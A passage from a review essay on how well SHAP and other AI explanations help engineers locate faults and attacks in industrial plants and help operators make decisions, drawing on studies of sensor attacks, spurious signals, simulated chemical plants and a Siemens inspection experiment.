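Ordinary SHAP did no better than guessing here. It did clearly better in the 2024 study, so the way Mishra and colleagues ran it may partly explain their result.

Their own method addresses the problem of impossible readings. To test a tank-level sensor, it finds the three past periods of normal operation in which the other sensors behaved most like they do now. It then replaces the tank-level readings with those from each period in turn and measures how far the anomaly score falls:

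share of sensor j = average of [score now − score with sensor j's readings replaced].

This test changes one sensor at a time and doesn't average over the orders in which sensors could be added, so it doesn't produce a Shapley value. It measures the model's response more directly, but it still left nearly half of the manipulated components out of the top three. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a similar replacement test and warns that the result shows how the detector's score responds but doesn't guarantee a physical cause.

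The most favourable result for SHAP comes from a small research reactor at Purdue University. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, simulated an intruder who hides an emergency shutdown by replaying old readings. They repeated a 20-second recording of steady operation five times in up to six of nine signals. A version of SHAP for time series, with a baseline that changes as the shutdown proceeds, identified the number of replayed signals and how long the replay lasted with at least 95% accuracy. The task was easier than finding one component among 51, and all six tests used the same type of event. But the result suggests that SHAP can work well when the plant's behaviour is predictable enough to provide a good baseline.

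There is also a mathematical reason why simple rankings are hard to beat. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, measured the evidence of an anomaly in a group of sensors S by

v(S) = ln [ probability of the readings in S if anomalous / probability if normal ].

If the sensors are independent, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Sensor i therefore adds the same amount, v(i), to every group it joins, so its Shapley value is v(i). For 20 sensors, the full calculation covers more than a million groups and gives the same answer as scoring each sensor alone.

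The two approaches differ when sensors are correlated. Fang and Blum studied two strongly correlated sensors, with a constant added to the reading of one. The Shapley value produced fewer errors than the single score when the sensors normally rose and fell together, but more when one normally rose as the other fell. A plant usually contains both kinds of pair, so neither approach is likely to be best for every pair.

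Other recent claims are harder to assess. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method that models the dependencies between SWaT's components identifies root causes almost perfectly. But the paper compares the method with GNNExplainer, a tool for neural networks that work on graphs, and not with SHAP or raw errors. *ASTRO* (2026) treats a single SHAP chart as confirmation that a detector had located an attack. The chart highlighted both the targeted level sensors and the pumps connected to them, so an engineer would still have had to separate cause from effect. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a British project that added SHAP and three other methods to two SWaT detectors. Together the detectors caught 40 of 41 attacks, but the article doesn't report how often the explanations identified the right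 component.

### When the fault is in the model

A designer may also want to know whether the model itself has learned a *spurious signal*, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, such as the word "portable" on the chest X-rays.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious signals and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested attributions, explanations in terms of human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also gave false alarms for models that didn't rely on a spurious signal.

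*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals, and proposed a score for comparing types of explanation. Both studies compare explanations from models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations from models that don't. This can show whether relying on the signal changes the explanations. But a designer usually has only the suspect model and nothing to compare it with.

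Neither study used infrastructure data, but plant data also has artefacts like the blurred background. Suppose a water company's old recording system smoothed its vibration readings and the new one doesn't. If most recorded pump faults date from the old system, a model could learn to recognise smoothing instead of faults. An attribution would give the largest share to the vibration sensor, as an engineer would expect from a good model. The same mistake could go unnoticed in an additive model, because a curve showing higher risk at low variability might look plausible.

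Attributions work better when the spurious signal is a named feature that looks out of place, as hydroelectric output did in Kruse and colleagues' model of Germany's reserve power. A designer can check for data leaks in a similar way. If the number of repair crews on the road has the largest attribution in a model that predicts outages, the model is probably using information recorded after the outage began.

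A suspiciously good score should prompt such a check. Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024), in *Demystifying Cyberattacks*, falsified data from a simulated solar installation by multiplying some values by a factor such as five and deleting others. Their detector separated attacks from normal data with an AUC of 1.00, a score they warned may indicate overfitting or a data leak. They then explained two cases with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. The charts looked reasonable, but that can't rule out a leak. Testing the detector on a separate recording, with changes much smaller than fivefold, would have been more informative.

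### From a suspicion to a test

Jutte and Odyurt used attributions to form a hypothesis and then tested it by retraining their model, which is the use that the evidence best supports. The attribution charts for their fault detector suggested that it needed a longer stretch of data. They retrained it with four times as many readings, and the gain in accuracy confirmed the idea. In the new attributions, the contribution of the signal's average level was larger and steadier, as they had predicted.

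The same division of labour applies to a designer's other tasks.

| Task | What an attribution can contribute | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faulty component | A list of perhaps ten to inspect first | An independent measurement or an inspection |
| Find a data leak | A large share for a feature that should not matter | Checking when the feature was recorded, then retraining without it |
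| Understand a group of errors | A possible cause | Changing the model and testing it on new cases |
| Rule out unknown spurious signals | Very little | No single test, though trials at other sites and in later periods help |
| Confirm a repair | A sign that the model now uses other features | Repeating the test that exposed the fault |

Once someone suspects a cause, testing it directly often takes little work. The water company could take 1,000 recordings of healthy pumps from the new system, smooth them as the old system did, and run the model again. If alarms rise from 20 to 300, the model is reacting to the smoothing, because nothing about the pumps has changed. If alarms stay near 20, the designer can drop smoothing as an explanation for the false alarms. The model might still use smoothing to recognise real faults, so the designer should next smooth or roughen recordings of those.

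## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

An operator often has to act within minutes, unlike an engineer, who can test a suspected model fault the next day. An explanation therefore helps an operator only if it leads to a better decision in that time. The best experiments concern visual inspection, where showing people the part of an image that influenced a model's output can help them considerably. The control-room experiments tested AI advice as a whole, and none of the experiments described below tested a Shapley chart on people running a plant or a grid.

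### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

The closest setting to a real control room is a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used in *Managing the unexpected*. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less critical alarms. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had an AI adviser as well. The adviser detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a shortened list of steps to correct it.

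Each participant faced three faults. In the first two, pressure fell in a methanol tank and the participant had to restore it. In the third, a cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating during the 18 minutes it took a colleague to make the repair.

In both tank faults, people with the AI adviser reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms than people with on-screen procedures alone. In the second fault, they also set the pump more accurately and ended with less serious consequences. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference among ten measures was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. If the ten tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 40% of the time.

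The share of participants who failed outright did not differ significantly between the AI group and its comparison group in any of the three scenarios. The analysis included only 21 people from each group, so it could have missed a useful difference. Alarm prioritisation, a much simpler aid, helped more in the flood. People who had it failed less often than people with the ordinary alarm list and kept the reactor under control for longer, although their settings were further from those in the written procedure.

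Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without the adviser. The study used the same simulator and three faults, so the two papers probably describe many of the same participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The AI group was again faster and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups.

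Abbas and colleagues' other results are harder to interpret. They write in the abstract that the adviser increased situational awareness (people's grasp of what is happening in the plant), but the AI group scored lower on the awareness questionnaires. It also scored lower on overall performance, even though it recovered faster and that grade depends largely on recovery time. Averaging three very different scenarios into one score per person may be part of the reason.

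Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. Some followed only the adviser, some used only the procedures, and others checked one against the other. Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's suggested settings as optimal, so the experiment could not show which of these people would have noticed bad advice.

The adviser combined a readable model with a black box. An influence diagram, a map of causes and probabilities built from expert knowledge and physical equations, identified the fault and the right procedure. A neural network then produced an exact controller setting. The screen showed that setting only if it fell within the range the diagram gave as reasonable, and otherwise showed just the range. This check is a practical way to limit a black box, whether or not the operator understands either model.

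Neither paper isolates the effect of an explanation, because the AI group received an early warning, a diagnosis and instructions together. Participants who rated the adviser as easier to understand had higher awareness scores, but this may be because people who already understood the plant well found the advice easier to follow.

### Showing inspectors where to look

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled test at a Siemens electronics factory. Forty-eight workers, randomly split into two groups, each judged 200 product images as faultless or defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. One group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI located a possible defect. Because the scores were identical in both groups, the comparison isolates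 the effect of the heatmap.

A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. The table gives the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items judged correctly and the share of faultless items judged correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
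| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Images with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
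| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmap raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 12 points. It did not slow them down, since workers with and without the heatmap took about five seconds per image. This is strong evidence that an explanation can improve skilled people's work on a real industrial task.

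In both experiments, people who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, largely because they overruled it when it was right. People who saw heatmaps made that mistake less often. The heatmaps also helped the factory workers catch the AI's errors, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without. That difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from over-reliance, in which people accept wrong advice because it looks convincing.

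A short calculation shows when this would matter. For a yes-or-no judgement, suppose that the AI is right in a share a of cases, that people follow it in a share f of those, and that they overrule it in a share r of the cases where it is wrong. The share of correct decisions is then

af + (1 − a)r.

With the radiologists' figures, the heatmap changes the share of correct decisions by 0.097a − 0.069(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. The share rises by about 8 percentage points if the AI is right 90% of the time and falls by almost 4 points if it is right only 20% of the time. The heatmap lowers the share when the AI's accuracy is below about 42%.

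A model that warns of overloads might be right on most days of the year but wrong on most of the extremely hot ones. Showing operators explanations of its predictions could then help them on average but harm them when a mistake is most dangerous. People may become more sceptical of a model as they see it fail, but they have little time to do so in a rare emergency.

### What happens in other experiments

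The Siemens result is better than most. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which include heatmaps of this kind. Some maps improved people's performance, but many made no difference and some made it worse. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect.

The task people were given mattered more. When they had to judge the image, as an inspector does, maps usually helped only where the AI was right. When they had to judge the AI, for example by predicting whether it would make a mistake, maps usually helped only where it was wrong. This second task is closer to a designer's work, so a map that helps a designer find a model's weaknesses may not help an inspector catch its errors.

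Müller also summarises two broader reviews, by Fok and Weld and by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered several kinds of data and explanation. Neither found that people performed better with AI and explanations than with the same AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with explained AI than with no AI. If a vendor compares operators using explained AI with operators using no AI, any improvement could therefore come entirely from the AI rather than the explanations.

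Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's output. This fits the factory result, because a worker who sees a heatmap over a missing component can look at that spot and confirm that the component is missing. A chart that assigns 130 megawatts of a demand forecast to temperature gives the operator no such way to check the forecast, which may be wrong even if the thermometer reading is right. The heatmap result is therefore weak evidence for showing SHAP charts in a control room, even though heatmaps and SHAP charts are both attributions.

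### Usefulness, trust and approval

People's opinions of an explanation are easier to collect than evidence of its effect on their decisions, and the two often differ. According to Müller, saliency maps often increased people's trust in an AI without improving how well they performed with it. In the formaldehyde plant, people who trusted the adviser more also reacted faster, which is dangerous when the advice is wrong, though useful otherwise. Britain's reserve-setting project likewise found that people approved of SHAP, which does not show that it improved their decisions.

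Fung, Zeng and Bauer surveyed seven professionals as part of their 2024 study of attributions for attacks on industrial plants. The professionals rated, from 1 to 5, how useful they would find different lists of components that might have caused an alarm. A list of five components scored 4.14 if it missed the true one 10% of the time, 2.57 at 30% and 1.57 at 50%. A list of twenty with a 10% miss rate scored lower than the equivalent list of five, at 3.14, presumably because a longer list takes more work to check.

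The sample of seven people is very small, so one person changing one rating by a point would move an average by 0.14. Most of them worked in security or engineering, not at a control desk, and they rated hypothetical lists without using them to find a fault. Still, the large drop from 4.14 to 1.57 suggests that a list's usefulness depends heavily on its accuracy. At the accuracy of the best method in that study, the average ratings were at most moderate.

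The participants also described false alarms that sent them on "wild goose chases". An inaccurate list of suspect components could cause more of these, since a crew might check five components before finding that none was responsible.

For a follow-up study, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect such systems. These practitioners often struggled more with the work that follows detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, than with detection itself. They also had limited data and little trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model behaves. Such a pilot could give practitioners better grounds for trust than an explanatory chart, provided it includes cases in which the model fails.

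Air traffic controllers can sometimes use a simple display to diagnose an AI's mistakes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage a simulated sector. The display marked which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. A controller pointed out that the difference was only 12 knots, so the gap would close by one nautical mile every five minutes.

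The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about such cases, a specific criticism that a designer could act on. But the sessions were an early design exercise, so they don't establish that the display would make controllers faster or safer. The controllers were also watching the agents rather than directing the traffic themselves, which left them more attention for criticism.

### How a correct explanation can fail

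An operator may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the model is right, even if it only describes how the model reached a wrong answer. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guide from the industrial research project EXPLAIN based on work with eight industrial uses of AI, reports that designers distinguish a model from its explanation but operators often don't. A poor chart may therefore lead an operator to reject a correct alarm, and a plausible one may make a false alarm more convincing. The guide recommends evaluating the model and the explanation separately.

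Reliance on advice can also leave operators less prepared to take over. Amazu and colleagues describe how people who mostly monitor an automated plant can lose track of what it is doing, and then suddenly have to act when the automation fails. An explanation could keep them involved, but only if they have the time and a reason to examine it. After months of correct advice, reading each explanation will seem like wasted effort.

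Time pressure makes this worse. Suppose 40 alarms arrive in ten minutes, which leaves 15 seconds for each. If reading an attribution chart takes 10 seconds, the operator has 5 seconds left to consider the plant, or has to ignore most of the charts. The Siemens workers had a much easier task in this respect, because they handled one image at a time and the heatmap lay over what they had to inspect.

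Explanations also fail when they don't address the decision an operator has to make. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, concludes that SHAP and similar methods make sense to data scientists but rarely show operators what to do. In its example, a system that monitors workers' fatigue, SHAP identified the movement of a chest sensor and the worker's maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors. A supervisor who sees these on a dashboard still has to decide whether the worker needs a break, a different task or a slower pace.

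Similarly, even a perfectly accurate Shapley chart for the earlier overload warning would not show the operator whether to restore the line or reduce the load, or how long either would take.

### The same problem with readable models

These difficulties also count against interpretable models if their defenders expect operators to catch errors by reading the model during a shift. For example, the additive model of electricity demand has a temperature curve that goes flat below −5 °C. On a Monday of −12 °C, the screen would show 900 megawatts plus 120 for temperature, 60 for the hour and 20 for the weekday, for a total of 1,100. The operator could find the sum correct and feel reassured, but the 120 is too low, and nothing in the list shows that.

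The simulated plant study is a further reason for caution. The adviser based its diagnosis on an influence diagram built from expert knowledge, yet its users scored lower on situational awareness and benefited little from it during the alarm flood. This evidence is only indirect, because participants saw the adviser's conclusions but not the diagram.

Defenders of readable models can reply that their main claim is about designers, who can correct the curve weeks before an operator sees a forecast, so the operator does not have to read the model at all. This is a good reply, but it means that operators should benefit from fewer bad forecasts rather than from better judgement. None of the experiments above tested this, because none compared a readable model with a black box explained by SHAP.

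### Alternatives to an attribution chart

A control room can show several other things alongside a model's output. The examples below use the overload warning. The entries for uncertainty and past events are invented, and the others follow from the figures given for that model.

| Display | What the operator might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley chart | High load +35 points, line outage +25 points | Does not compare possible actions |
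| Uncertainty | Risk between 40% and 85%, with few similar cases in the data | Does not suggest what to do |
| Similar past events | Five afternoons with high load and the same line out, three of which led to an overload | Rare events have few precedents, and earlier operators may have intervened |
| "What if" simulation | Risk falls to 25% if the line returns, or to 15% if load returns to normal | Depends on the quality of the model or simulator |
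| Language-model summary | A sentence giving the main reasons and what to check | Can make a misleading attribution sound convincing |

An uncertainty display is most useful when it shows operators when to rely on the model less than usual. It could have helped with the loss of accuracy calculated from the radiologists' figures by marking the cases where following the AI was risky. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that would alert operators in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions, so that they are not brought in at the last moment. However, the display has to be accurate in rare conditions, because operators will get no warning if the model is wrong on a cold night but reports high confidence.

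Operators can compare past events with their own experience, but it is hard to decide which events are similar to the current one. Two afternoons may have the same load and temperature but different lines in service, and a program that ignored the lines would offer a misleading precedent. The records should also show what operators did at the time, because load cuts can hide a danger in these records, as they did in the training data.

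A "what if" simulation comes closest to answering the operator's question. If it uses a physical simulator of the whole grid, it can also show side effects, such as another line overloading after the first one recovers. Rerunning only the learned model is faster but repeats any error the model has learned. The simulation also has to finish in time for the operator to use it, which is easier when planning for tomorrow than during a fault.

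GridOptions, the advisory tool already in use in a grid control room, follows a similar idea. It shows operators evidence for and against several options instead of giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes better use of operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and unjustified distrust. This is plausible, but they present it as a design principle, not as an experimental result. Comparing options also takes longer than accepting one, so the approach is better suited to problems that GridOptions predicts hours ahead than to sudden emergencies.

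Language models can turn any of these displays into ordinary sentences. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) does this for a neural network that detects faults in power systems. The program gives a language model the SHAP or LIME results and measures of the explanation's quality. The language model then writes five points on topics such as the most influential features and possible limitations.

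They report nearly perfect scores for fidelity and stability. For SHAP, their fidelity score measures how closely the shares add up to the model's output, which exact Shapley values do by definition. Stability measures whether the shares stay roughly the same when the input changes slightly. Neither measures whether the sentences are right or whether anyone makes better decisions after reading them. Müller found that automated scores for saliency maps typically disagreed with the results of tests on people, so scores like these are a poor substitute for such tests.

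Better wording also can't correct a misleading attribution. In the earlier example of a regulator that held a line's flow steady, the Shapley chart gave the wind a positive share and the regulator none. A language model using that chart could generate a clear explanation that names the wind as the cause. The explanation would be better if it were based on simulation results or plant records and linked each statement to the figure behind it, so that the operator could check the important statements.

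A utility could compare these displays in its own training simulator. All groups of operators would use the same model, but each group would have a different display, and some scenarios would include wrong advice under realistic time pressure. Suppose operators overrule wrong advice half the time without any explanation, and the utility hopes a display will raise this to 70%. The utility would need about 93 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so a utility with a small control room would need more scenarios or a joint trial with other utilities.
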